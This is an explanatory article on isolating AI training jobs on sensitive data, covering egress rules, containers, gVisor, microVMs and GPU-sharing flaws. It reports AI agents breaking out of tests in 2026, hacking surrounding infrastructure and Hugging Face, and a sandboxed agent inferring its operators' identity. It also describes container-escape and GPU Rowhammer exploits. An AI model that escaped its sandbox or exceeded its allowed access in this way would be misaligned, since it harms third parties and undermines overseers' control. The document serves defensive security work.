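# Locked-down compute for training AI models on sensitive data: isolation, network limits, secure GPU access and their costs

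## What is being protected, and from whom

Locked-down compute is a general term for computers that an organisation cuts off from most of the outside world to train AI models on data that must not leak. Hospitals use such systems for patient records, defence agencies for classified files, laboratories for hazardous biological data, and companies for trade secrets. An older, related idea in medicine is the trusted research environment (TRE), a controlled facility where approved researchers analyse sensitive records without taking them away.

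Sensitive training data is hard to protect because a computer has to read it during training. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contrasts a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, with other valuable files. The owner of a root certificate key, one of the master keys behind secure web browsing, can keep it off the internet, split it among several people and put it under guard. Nobody can do that with the weights of a model in use, because a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. It also has to decrypt the training records before the model can learn from them.

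### One training job, from stored notes to finished model

A hypothetical hospital group wants a language model to draft discharge letters. It has two million clinical notes of about 3 kilobytes each, or 6 gigabytes in all. It plans to fine-tune a publicly available model with 8 billion weights, which means continuing the model's training on these notes. A training job is one run of the training program, including its code, data, processors and outputs.

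The notes are encrypted at rest on disk, and a separate service holds the key. When the training job loads them, they cross the network encrypted in transit, usually with the same protocol that protects web pages. Someone who steals the disk or taps the network cable can't read the notes.

This protection ends in the server's main memory. There the notes must be decrypted so that the CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs the training program, can split them into tokens, fragments of words that each have a number. Anyone who copies the tokens can turn them back into text, because the list that maps numbers to fragments comes with the public model. The CPU then sends the tokens in batches to the GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do thousands of arithmetic operations at once and carry out nearly all the computation in training. On an ordinary server, the batches are unencrypted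 both on the link from CPU to GPU and in the GPU's own memory, where they sit alongside the weights.

For each batch, the GPUs calculate how to change every weight so that the model predicts the notes slightly better. Any sizable job uses several GPUs, often in several servers, and at each step they add up their partial results and share the sum, an operation called all-reduce. This traffic is commonly left unencrypted between servers for speed. It contains proposed weight changes rather than the notes themselves, but attackers can sometimes reconstruct training text from those changes, so the hospital should treat the traffic as patient data.

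The job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the optimiser's state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight). At two bytes per weight, the model alone takes up 16 gigabytes, and a checkpoint that includes the optimiser's state takes up roughly 100. The checkpoint passes through main memory on its way to storage, where encryption at rest covers it again. The last checkpoint contains the model the hospital wanted, and it may still contain patient data, because language models can memorise and reproduce passages of their training text. Log files can also contain patient data and are easily forgotten. A program that crashes on a badly formatted note may well print the note in its error message.

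While the job runs, which may take days, the notes are readable in main memory, on the link to the GPUs, in GPU memory and in any logs that have captured them. Encryption in use, usually called confidential computing, is meant to prevent much of this exposure by having the hardware hide data from the machine's operator even while the processors work on it.

Who can read the memory of an ordinary server depends on the software underneath the job. The operating-system kernel is the core part of an operating system, which allocates memory and controls files and devices. (A "GPU kernel" is unrelated. It is a function that runs on a GPU.) Most training jobs run in a container, a packaged program with its own view of files and processes. All containers on a machine share the host's operating-system kernel. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own operating-system kernel, and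 a program called the hypervisor keeps VMs apart from each other.

Sharing a kernel matters because operating-system kernels have many flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the Linux kernel project, which patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 alone. Probably few of those would have let an attacker escape a container. But a patch helps only once it is installed, and someone running a week-long training job has a reason to put off the restart.

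### Six adversaries

An outside intruder starts with no access and looks for a way in, such as a stolen password, an unpatched login server or a key left in a public file. Ordinary firewalls are designed for this kind of attacker.

A malicious software package gets into the system when the hospital installs it, so its author does not have to break in. A training program can use hundreds of packages by outside authors, and each one runs with the job's permissions, in the same memory as the decrypted notes.

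The insider has a legitimate account, perhaps as a researcher whose work requires the notes or an administrator who looks after the storage. An intruder who steals such an account gains the same access, so defences against the two overlap. According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), the company limits these accounts by requiring more than one person to approve access to storage that holds sensitive weights, and by ending that access after a set period unless someone renews it.

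If the hospital rents its GPUs, it also has to consider other customers on the same hardware, who may try to break into its rented area, and the cloud operator, whose staff control the hypervisor and the building. An ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of every VM it runs. In a May 2024 post on secure infrastructure, OpenAI wrote that a weakness in one customer's area should never expose another customer's weights, and that those weights should be out of reach of cloud engineers, datacentre technicians and anyone who has recruited them or stolen their credentials. These were still goals, which OpenAI said would take research and investment to meet.

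The sixth adversary is an AI agent, a language model that acts by writing and running code. The hospital might ask one to clean up the notes or repair a job that keeps crashing, and the job would then run code that no person has read. The agent counts as an adversary even if it isn't trying to steal anything, because it may work around a restriction that blocks its task.

AI agents have already acted outside the limits set for them. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of whether OpenAI's models could exploit vulnerable software. During the test, the models hacked the infrastructure around it and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports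 that most of the break-ins used basic means, including the reuse of exposed credentials. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, disclosed its own incident, in which agents took sustained action against real people and organisations.

All of these tests involved hacking tasks, so a model overshooting its task in them is weaker evidence about how a model would behave when tidying clinical notes. An experiment from April 2026 is closer to the hospital's case. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off area for running untrusted code, on its research platform. Just by looking around, and despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

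### Why blocking inbound connections does not stop theft

Many organisations start securing a sensitive system by blocking inbound traffic, meaning connection attempts from outside. This helps against intruders but does not restrict code that is already inside the system.

Suppose one of the hospital's packages is malicious. It waits until the job has loaded the notes, reads them from memory, and opens a connection to the attacker's server. Because this connection starts inside the firewall, it counts as outbound traffic (also called egress), and rules about inbound connections don't apply. Firewalls also normally allow replies on such connections, because web pages couldn't load without them. The attacker can therefore send instructions back over the same connection and control the code by hand. At one gigabit per second, copying out all 6 gigabytes of notes would take under a minute, and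 copying the 16 gigabytes of weights would take a little over two minutes.

The remedy is to block outbound traffic as well, except to an allowlist of permitted destinations. OpenAI reported in June 2024 that its research environment worked this way, and that it used private network links to its cloud services to keep the list short. The company gave no figures on how effective the rule had been and deliberately withheld details of its monitoring.

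An outbound rule also can't stop every leak. The cloud operator can read the VM's memory from the underlying host without sending traffic through the hospital's firewall, and a researcher with permission to export results can export the wrong ones. The table rates the main controls against each of the six adversaries. "Strong" means that the control removes the adversary's usual route, and "partial" means that it narrows the route or limits the damage. The grades are inferred from how each control works, and nobody has measured them.

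| Control | Outside intruder | Malicious package | Insider | Another customer | Cloud operator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing inbound connections | Strong | None | None | Partial | None | None |
| Refusing outbound connections, with a short allowlist | Partial | Strong | Partial | None | None | Strong |
| Static package mirror (an internal copy of approved packages, with no internet connection) | None | Strong | None | None | None | Partial |
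| Container or VM around the job | Partial | Partial | None | Strong with a VM, partial with a container | None | Partial |
| Encryption at rest and in transit | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| Confidential computing, with attestation (a signed hardware report of what software is running) | Partial | None | Partial | Strong | Strong | None |
| Time-limited access with approval by several people | Partial | None | Strong | None | None | Partial |

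No row is strong in every column. Confidential computing, the most elaborate item on the list, doesn't protect against the package or the agent, because it shields the job only from what is outside it, and both are part of the job. A static mirror screens what goes into the job but doesn't protect against whoever owns the machine. Some of the strong grades also depend on how the control is set up. For instance, an allowlist that includes a public file-sharing site is hardly a barrier.

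### How attackers changed in 2026

Many of the partial grades depend on attacks taking a lot of work. An intruder who gets onto one server still has to map the network and find a second weakness, then a third, and most give up or make a mistake. With AI models, this work takes much less effort.

The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI uses to test models. In April 2026 the institute announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had planted a route for models to find. The institute has since built several harder test networks, which it calls ranges. It planted no route in the hardest one, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing,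 building and securing Zero Energy, worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and had the NCSC review the design. The fictional company that owns the network does sensitive commercial research, so it is a fair stand-in for organisations that need locked-down compute.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 in model usage. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

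The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three other advantages: the range had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, it was smaller than most corporate networks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but in effect they began as an attacker who already has a foothold.

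That error makes the result weak evidence about outside intruders, who must first get in. It matters less for the hospital, because a malicious package or a misbehaving agent starts with a foothold. AISI also kept internet access off throughout, as a locked-down cluster would, and the models still got through. Turning off internet access therefore does not stop a capable attacker from moving around inside. The runs did not test whether a model could carry data out to a server on the internet, or whether an alert defender would have caught it.

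Few attackers can use GPT-6.2 Astra in the form that AISI tested, because OpenAI released it with safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. But when a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone who has them can train the safeguards away. In mid-2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. If that lag also holds for attacks on hardened networks, which is a guess, a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra would become free to download between about March and June 2027.

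The attacks the NCSC was seeing in late 2026 were cruder. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had observed more AI-assisted attacks since September, that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools were noisy and so easy to detect. The NCSC thinks standard good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. It worries that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Good practice is also hard to maintain. AISI's specialists spent five months on Zero Energy, with an expert review of the design, and a misconfiguration still gave the models unintended access.

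## Isolating the training job: containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A barrier around the training job protects the rest of the server: other jobs' data, the keys the server uses to talk to the rest of the cluster, and often the firewall rules that keep the job off the internet, which someone who takes over the server can switch off. The barrier can't keep a malicious package or a misbehaving agent from the hospital's notes, because the package or agent starts inside the job.

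The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much an attacker can gain from one server. According to the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI's models got in by feeding a malicious dataset to a processing pipeline. They then gained server-level control, harvested credentials and reached several internal clusters.

### What a container restricts

Container software on Linux combines several restrictions, because Linux has no single container mechanism. In the talk *From fork() to Fleet*, Bhardwaj (2026), an engineer on OpenAI's agent infrastructure, adds these restrictions one at a time.

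Namespaces limit what a program can see. In its own process namespace, the training program may be process number 1 and see only two or three others, while hundreds more run on the same server. A mount namespace gives it a private view of the file system, so it has no path to another job's notes even if they are on the same disk. A network namespace gives it private network interfaces.

Control groups (cgroups) limit how much of a server's resources a program can use, but they do little to keep data secret. Without them, a loop that keeps starting new processes can bring down the whole server.

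System-call filters limit the requests, known as system calls, that a program can make to the operating-system kernel, for example to open a file or a network connection. The Linux filter, seccomp, checks each call and some of its arguments against a list before the kernel acts on it. The usual list is permissive. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted 361 calls that Docker, a widely used container program, allows unconditionally by default. Bhardwaj objects to stricter lists because nobody knows in advance which calls an open-ended agent will need, so a tight filter blocks legitimate work. A training job repeats much the same operations for days, so a tight filter should suit it better.

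Dropping privileges limits what a program can do even when it runs as root, the administrator account. Linux divides root's powers into "capabilities", such as changing network settings, and a container can start without them.

The host kernel, the operating-system kernel of the physical server, enforces all of these restrictions and records which ones apply to each process. An attacker who can run code inside the host kernel can edit those records, so one flaw in any part of the kernel that the container can reach may defeat every layer.

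Copy Fail, a flaw that the security firm Theori disclosed in April 2026, came close to this worst case. Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, describes a 732-byte script that gave an ordinary user root on essentially every Linux system shipped since 2017. The flaw, in the kernel's encryption interface, let a process overwrite four bytes at a time in the kernel's in-memory copies of files. The default filter could have blocked that interface, but Docker (2026) acknowledged that versions before 29.4.3 allowed it. Four weeks after the disclosure, Ubuntu still had no kernel patch, so its users had to update Docker instead.

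Sometimes the layers do stop an attack. Google Cloud reported that another 2026 kernel flaw affected its standard Kubernetes clusters but not its more restricted Autopilot clusters, unless a customer had turned off the system-call filter or allowed containers to administer the network. The security company Field Effect reports that attackers have begun to exploit an older flaw in cgroups. Seccomp blocks this attack, as do AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux systems that restrict what each program can access.

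These successes justify using every layer, but they don't show that the layers can be relied on. Google Cloud wrote that containers "do not provide a robust security boundary" when it warned customers about Fragnesia, a different kernel flaw. In August attackers were escaping containers through a flaw in the code that handles fragmented IPv6 packets. Gridinsoft's *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape* reports that US federal agencies had until August 30 to apply the vendor's guidance and check their systems for signs of intrusion.

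### Refusing privileged containers

Anyone who can start a container can usually request a privileged one, which runs with most of these restrictions switched off. Developers do this to run software that the restrictions would otherwise block. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Daytona, one of the five sandbox products they tested, always ran its containers as privileged. This turned off seccomp and AppArmor, and a customer could restore them only by editing the product's source code. In the same study, 10 of 28 probes inside a Daytona container read details of the host, including the serial numbers of its disks.

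Kubernetes, the software that OpenAI and many other organisations use to run containers across a cluster, can refuse such requests. Every request goes to a central API server, which checks who is asking and whether they have permission, then applies admission rules before anything starts. OpenAI used admission rules in 2024 to set a baseline for container privileges and network access. A minimal version for the hospital is a label on one part of the cluster:

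```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Namespace
metadata:
  name: training
  labels:
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: restricted
```

A Kubernetes namespace is a named section of the cluster and is unrelated to the Linux namespaces above. If a researcher now submits a container with `privileged: true` to the `training` namespace, Kubernetes rejects it with an error. The "restricted" level also requires containers to run as an ordinary user, drop their capabilities and keep a system-call filter. It blocks their direct access to the host's files, processes and network.

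The label doesn't control which kind of isolation a job gets, so the hospital can add an admission rule with a condition such as `has(object.spec.runtimeClassName) && object.spec.runtimeClassName == "gvisor"`, where "gvisor" is whatever name its administrators gave that option. Researchers must not have permission to edit either rule. Some system software, including parts of the GPU driver set-up, needs privileges and has to run in a separate section. Admission rules check only the settings requested for a container at the start, so they can't stop a container with modest settings from exploiting a kernel flaw later.

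### One system call, three routes

Suppose the training program makes a system call to read the next block of notes from a file.

When a program in a plain container reads a file, the CPU switches from user mode, where programs run with few powers, to kernel mode, and the host kernel handles the request itself. The kernel checks the request against the filter, looks up the file and copies the data into the program's memory. Nothing slows the request down, but the program interacts directly with a very large body of privileged code.

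gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, puts a substitute kernel in between. This program, the Sentry, implements much of the Linux interface but runs in user mode. It intercepts the read and handles it itself, with a helper program, the Gofer, to reach the file system. The Sentry still needs the host kernel for some things, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that its own filter allowed only 84 calls. An attacker would have to take over the Sentry or the Gofer and then find a flaw in the host kernel that those calls can reach. Compatibility suffers, because gVisor doesn't implement every Linux call. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that it runs fewer programs than Docker does, and rates its isolation below a full VM's because it still depends on the host's operating system.

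A small VM, or microVM, has its own complete operating-system kernel, called the guest kernel. Programs such as Firecracker, which Amazon built for its Lambda service, run these VMs. The guest kernel handles the read, and if the block is already in the VM's memory, the host does nothing. Otherwise, the guest kernel requests it from the VM's virtual disk. The CPU leaves the VM, Firecracker fetches the data on the host, and the VM resumes. An attacker who becomes root in the VM or takes over the guest kernel still controls only the VM. To get out, they must break Firecracker's virtual devices or KVM, the part of the host kernel that runs VMs. Firecracker's filter allowed 55 system calls in the same tests. Kata Containers wraps each container in a microVM, so people can keep using ordinary container tools.

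Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran all five products with default settings on one physical server. Over 100 runs of a short Python data-processing script, the plain container made 62 different kinds of system call to the host, gVisor made 41 and Firecracker made 13. Fewer kinds of call expose less host code, though the count doesn't measure how many bugs that code has.

The same study shows that configuration can undo some of the advantage. Arrakis, a small-VM sandbox that Bhardwaj developed before he joined OpenAI, let ordinary programs inside the VM open a working KVM interface, which exposed more code to attack. It also shipped with VM software from February 2025, which was over 15 months old at the time of the study. Developers of such software often release a fix on the day a flaw becomes public, but a product that keeps shipping the old version remains vulnerable.

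Some attacks bypass the barrier. In 2026 Google Cloud warned of flaws in containerd, the program that prepares containers on the host. One flaw let an attacker read arbitrary host files. The flaws affected every Google Kubernetes configuration, because containerd does part of its work before gVisor starts. gVisor did better against flaws in the host kernel. Google listed its gVisor-based service as unaffected by Fragnesia and by the flaw that Autopilot's defaults had blocked. Srnka, E2B's head of engineering, reported that Copy Fail did not affect E2B's sandboxes, which run on Firecracker. He has an interest in the product, but a separate guest kernel should give this result.

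### Measured costs

Two recent benchmarks cover most of the options. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) reports the average of five runs of each test on a physical server with eight CPU cores. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which sells a competing product, so they had an interest in the others looking slow. *Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, Imperial College London and other institutions, also promotes its researchers' own system. The researchers started a tiny web server 1,000 times under each system and timed its first reply, then measured a million round trips to a server that was already running.

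| Test | Plain container | gVisor | Kata Containers | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container start (Moore and Zenla) | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 1.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Start to first web reply, median (Segarra and colleagues) | Not tested | 0.16 s | Not tested | 1.06 s, or 0.07 s from a saved snapshot |
| Finding prime numbers, overhead (Moore and Zenla) | Baseline | 0.3% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel, overhead (Moore and Zenla) | Baseline | At least 67% | At least 60% | Did not run |
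| Web round trip, median (Segarra and colleagues) | 0.12 ms (ordinary process, no container) | 0.39 ms | Not tested | 0.24 ms |

Moore and Zenla suspect that Firecracker made poor use of its four virtual CPUs, so its 100% overhead on prime numbers probably reflects a set-up problem. They gave the compilation results relative to Edera's product, and the compilation overheads here are converted from those using the interpretation most favourable to gVisor and Kata. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that runs every agent job in its own Firecracker VM and reports boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The longer times in the table also include setting up the network or starting a container inside the VM.

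gVisor and Kata add almost no overhead to pure computation, because arithmetic needs no system calls. Compiling the Linux kernel has high overhead because it starts many processes and accesses many files. A training job is mostly arithmetic, and its start-up time hardly matters, since 2.4 seconds is less than a thousandth of a percent of a three-day run.

gVisor's effect on file access is harder to measure. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's use of gVisor on Kubernetes, reports an overhead of about 20 to 40% for sequential reads, plus 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection. These benchmarks are easy to get wrong. In August 2026 a user reported that gVisor read and wrote files five to six times faster than a plain container. Koopmans (2026) replied on the gVisor mailing list, in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, that something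 had to be wrong with the test.

At 1 gigabyte per second, the hospital's 6 gigabytes of notes take 6 seconds to read, and a 40% overhead adds 2.4 seconds. Storing the two million notes as separate files would be slower, because each file has to be opened and closed through the Sentry. Packing them into a few large files avoids most of that delay. Writing a 100-gigabyte checkpoint at 2 gigabytes per second takes 50 seconds, and gVisor adds up to 20 seconds if it slows writes as much as reads. If the job saves one checkpoint an hour and waits for each to finish, the overhead is about 0.6%.

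For an AI agent that runs thousands of short pieces of code, each in a fresh sandbox, start-up time dominates. At the median start-up times reported by Segarra and colleagues, 10,000 starts take nearly three hours of machine time with Firecracker, 27 minutes with gVisor and under 12 minutes with Firecracker snapshots. gVisor's start-up times were also erratic, with about one start in a hundred taking 1.2 seconds or more. *Sandlock* (2026) cuts start-up time to about 5 milliseconds by using only the host kernel's filters, but a flaw in the host kernel is then again enough to let code escape.

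None of these benchmarks used a GPU, which is their largest gap for training. Firecracker doesn't support GPUs (*Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler*, 2026), so the hospital couldn't run its main training job there. It could still use Firecracker for CPU-only work, such as cleaning the notes.

### OpenAI's move towards stronger isolation

In June 2024 OpenAI used gVisor for "some higher-risk tasks" in its research clusters, as an extra layer on top of Kubernetes. It didn't say which tasks.

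By July 2026 Bhardwaj was advising people who build agent sandboxes to start with small VMs. He argued that gVisor leaves the host kernel reachable in two steps, and that AI models are getting better at finding and chaining bugs. The Zero Energy results five months later support his point about chaining, though that range tested movement through a network, not escapes from gVisor. He accepted that with small VMs, switches between VM and host are slow, the host can't quickly reclaim memory that a VM has taken, and GPU access is awkward. But he thought engineers could work around slowness, whereas "system tricks" couldn't "hide security breaches".

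That argument is strongest for agents, which may need to run anything a Linux computer can run. It is weaker for the hospital's training job, which uses a fixed set of programs that the hospital can test under gVisor beforehand.

OpenAI says the models that attacked Hugging Face in July got out of their test environment through an unknown flaw in an internal package proxy, a service that fetches software from the internet. The sandboxes were deliberately allowed to use the proxy, so a stronger sandbox would not have closed that route.

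OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) nonetheless made stronger sandboxes compulsory for any research job that runs untrusted code, including code written by a model. The company didn't specify a technology, such as gVisor or small VMs. The rule also covers software that could be compromised by processing a model's output. For the hospital, that would include a program that opens files an agent has cleaned, because a malformed file can exploit a bug in that program. OpenAI had earlier paused some of this work and let jobs resume only as they met the new requirements.

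### A whole server to oneself

The hospital could also rent bare-metal servers, which are physical machines with no hypervisor and no other customers. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (Anjali and Swift, 2025) compares what different kinds of isolation share. Plain containers and gVisor share the host kernel, while Firecracker and full VMs share only the hardware and some of the network. Separate physical machines share nothing, but their capacity sits idle when the customer doesn't need it.

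A bare-metal server has no other customers on it and avoids the overhead of virtualisation. It also has no hypervisor, which would be the cloud operator's easiest way to read the job's memory, though the operator's staff still control the building and may control the machine's firmware. Moore and Zenla note that Amazon's bare-metal servers start at over $4 an hour, compared with less than a cent for its smallest VM. That comparison exaggerates the premium for training, because a customer whose job uses every GPU in a server pays for the whole machine either way.

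None of this restrains a malicious package. On a bare-metal server with plain containers, it can use one kernel flaw to take over the entire machine, and if it can alter the firmware, it may still be there when the next job starts. So the hospital still needs a barrier around untrusted code. Small VMs are easier to use on bare metal because they need CPU virtualisation features that many rented VMs don't pass on.

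The hospital could reasonably run the main training job in a tightly restricted container on dedicated servers, and run any code an agent writes in small VMs on other machines. If each training server runs one job at a time and the hospital wipes it afterwards, an attacker who escapes the container finds little more data than they already had. They would still gain the server's credentials and its place on the network, so the hospital should keep as few credentials there as it can and enforce its outbound network rules on separate equipment that the server cannot reconfigure.

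## Giving an isolated job access to GPUs

A GPU gives a training job a way around many of the barriers described so far. It is almost a separate computer, with its own memory and firmware, and it can read and write the server's main memory. The training program controls it through a driver, much of which runs in the host's operating-system kernel.

### What the container receives

If the hospital's container requests four GPUs, it receives a device file for each one, from `/dev/nvidia0` to `/dev/nvidia3`, plus `/dev/nvidiactl` and `/dev/nvidia-uvm`, which all four share. A device file has a name and permissions like any other file, but opening it connects the program to a driver. The container also receives the host's copies of NVIDIA's driver libraries, because their version has to match the part of the driver in the host's kernel.

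The libraries send commands to the driver with ioctl, a system call whose meaning depends on the device. According to *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design document for gVisor's GPU support, training data generally moves through shared memory instead. The driver maps this memory into the program's address space, and the program reads and writes it directly.

System-call filters give only coarse control over what a job can ask the GPU driver to do. Seccomp can check which ioctl request a program makes, but it can't inspect parameters that the program leaves in memory. One of the NVIDIA requests that every GPU program needs uses such a parameter to select from a second set of commands, so a filter that allows the request allows all of them. A bug in the driver can give a program control of the host kernel, and in 2023 NVIDIA was publishing driver vulnerabilities in batches every three to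 four months.

gVisor can't substitute its own code for this driver, as it does for much of Linux, so it filters and forwards. A component called nvproxy copies each command into the Sentry, gVisor's substitute kernel, and reissues it to the host's driver. It forwards only commands on a list, which the developers compiled by running many GPU programs. gVisor's *GPU Support* acknowledges the limits of this approach. A flaw in a listed command is as exploitable as it would be without gVisor. nvproxy also doesn't check the memory buffers that a command hands to the GPU.

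gVisor therefore still protects the host from ordinary Linux flaws, but the hospital has to install NVIDIA's driver updates promptly. That takes some planning, because each gVisor release supports only certain driver versions. The developers describe the GPU overhead as negligible without giving a figure. This is plausible for training, since the data doesn't pass through nvproxy.

### Flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

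On most systems, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit puts the device files and libraries into the container. It does this from the host, with administrator privileges, before the container's own restrictions take effect.

In September 2024, the cloud security company Wiz reported a flaw (CVE-2024-0132) in all versions of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit up to 1.16.1. The toolkit checked certain file paths in the container and used them a moment later. Between those two steps, a malicious container image (the packaged files from which a container starts) could change where a path led, which exposed the host's whole file system to the container. An attacker could then take over the server. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected more than 35% of cloud environments.

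Wiz later reported that several cloud providers had been vulnerable, and that in some cases an attacker could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. The flaw also affected gVisor, because the toolkit ran outside the sandbox.

NVIDIA's first fix, version 1.16.2, was incomplete. Version 1.17.4 closed the remaining hole, tracked separately as CVE-2025-23359, by no longer mounting a set of compatibility libraries from the container by default. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* show that the feature returned one version later through a new hook, a small program that the toolkit runs on the host as a container starts.

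The new hook had a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz reported to NVIDIA at a hacking contest in May 2025. The hook ran as root on the host but inherited environment variables (named settings) from the container's image. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a malicious image could use these variables to run its own code as root on the host. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity and was most dangerous for cloud services that let customers run their own images on shared GPU servers. It affected versions up to 1.17.7, but versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only on systems using the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard for describing devices to container software.

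Version 1.17.8 fixed the flaw with a very small change. It gives each hook its own environment variable, which stops the hook from inheriting the image's variables, according to *CVE-2025-23266*, a technical analysis by the blogger kidbomb. Version 1.18.0 then made CDI the basis of the toolkit's default mode. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes another flaw in the gap between a check and its use, which affects versions up to 1.19.0 and has a severity score of 8.5. Version 1.19.1 fixes it.

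The "restricted" Kubernetes label wouldn't have stopped the 2024 and 2025 attacks, because the toolkit acts before the label's restrictions apply. The hospital should run only images it has built from software it has checked, and keep the toolkit up to date. Wiz also recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a VM with the toolkit inside it.

### How the IOMMU limits a GPU's reach

GPUs, network adapters and disks can read and write main memory without going through the CPU, a technique called direct memory access (DMA). With no check on DMA, anyone who took full control of a GPU could read another job's notes from main memory or overwrite the host kernel.

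The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit between devices and main memory, provides that check. For each device, the host kernel or hypervisor fills in a table of the memory pages the device may read or write. When the GPU requests an address, the IOMMU looks it up in the GPU's table. If there is an entry, the IOMMU translates the address to a physical location; otherwise, it blocks the request.

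The hospital has to confirm that the IOMMU is on. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) relays a report on two attacks that gave a GPU program control of the whole machine. Both attacks required the IOMMU to be off, which, according to the report, is the default in the BIOS settings that a server reads when it starts.

Turning on the IOMMU narrows the attack but doesn't rule it out, because the GPU still needs access to the memory it uses to communicate with its driver. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a GPU they had already compromised to write false values to that memory, which the IOMMU permitted. The driver relied on those values and wrote outside its own memory, and the attackers gained root on the host.

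### Four ways to share GPUs

Whole-GPU passthrough assigns a physical GPU to one VM. The host's driver releases the card, and the VM loads a driver and controls the hardware directly. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough*, which covers an experimental feature, notes that nothing else on the host can be using that GPU. Passthrough depends on the IOMMU. Without it, the VM could program the GPU to read the host's memory.

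NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits some data-centre GPUs in hardware into as many as seven parts, each with its own processors and its own section of memory and main cache.

A virtual GPU (vGPU) gives each VM what looks like its own card, while a manager on the host divides up the real one. The VMs usually take turns on the card's processors, but each has a fixed share of its memory. Current data-centre GPUs present several "virtual functions" to the server, and the host assigns one to each VM, as Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines* explains.

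Time-slicing lets ordinary programs or containers take turns on one GPU, without giving each a fixed share of its memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) is a variant that lets them run at the same time.

| Method | GPU memory | Caches | Driver | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU passed to a VM | Separate | Separate | Separate, one in each VM | Normally affect only that VM |
| MIG | Separate sections | Main cache divided, some smaller caches shared | Shared between containers | Mostly contained, but resetting the GPU stops everyone |
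| vGPU with turns | Fixed shares of the same memory | Shared | One in each VM, plus a shared manager on the host | Resetting the GPU stops everyone |
| Time-slicing | One pool, separated by page tables | Shared | Shared | One program's fault can stop the others |

Page tables record which parts of physical memory each program may use. On a time-sliced GPU, only page tables stop another team's program from accessing the hospital's weights. MPS also keeps programs out of each other's memory, but an error in one program can affect the others. gVisor's developers were unsure whether MPS was safe to offer to sandboxed containers.

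Administrators can combine some of these methods, for example by giving each VM its own MIG partition. Combining MIG with gVisor is harder, because gVisor doesn't expose the device files that MIG mainly uses.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

A GPU's page tables are stored in the GPU's own memory, which makes them vulnerable to Rowhammer attacks. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row many thousands of times in quick succession, which can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip their bits. The attacker only needs permission to run code on the GPU, which every training job has.

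*GPUHammer* (2025) described the first such attack on a separate graphics card. The attack hammered each memory bank for 30 hours and produced eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. A few flips were enough to damage a model's accuracy.

In GPUBreach, a program used bit flips to corrupt an entry in its own page table, which gave it access to all of the GPU's memory. In tests on an A6000 that several programs shared by time-slicing, Lin and colleagues extracted cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. They also changed one instruction in a shared mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of image models from as high as 80% to zero. They did not test MIG or vGPU.

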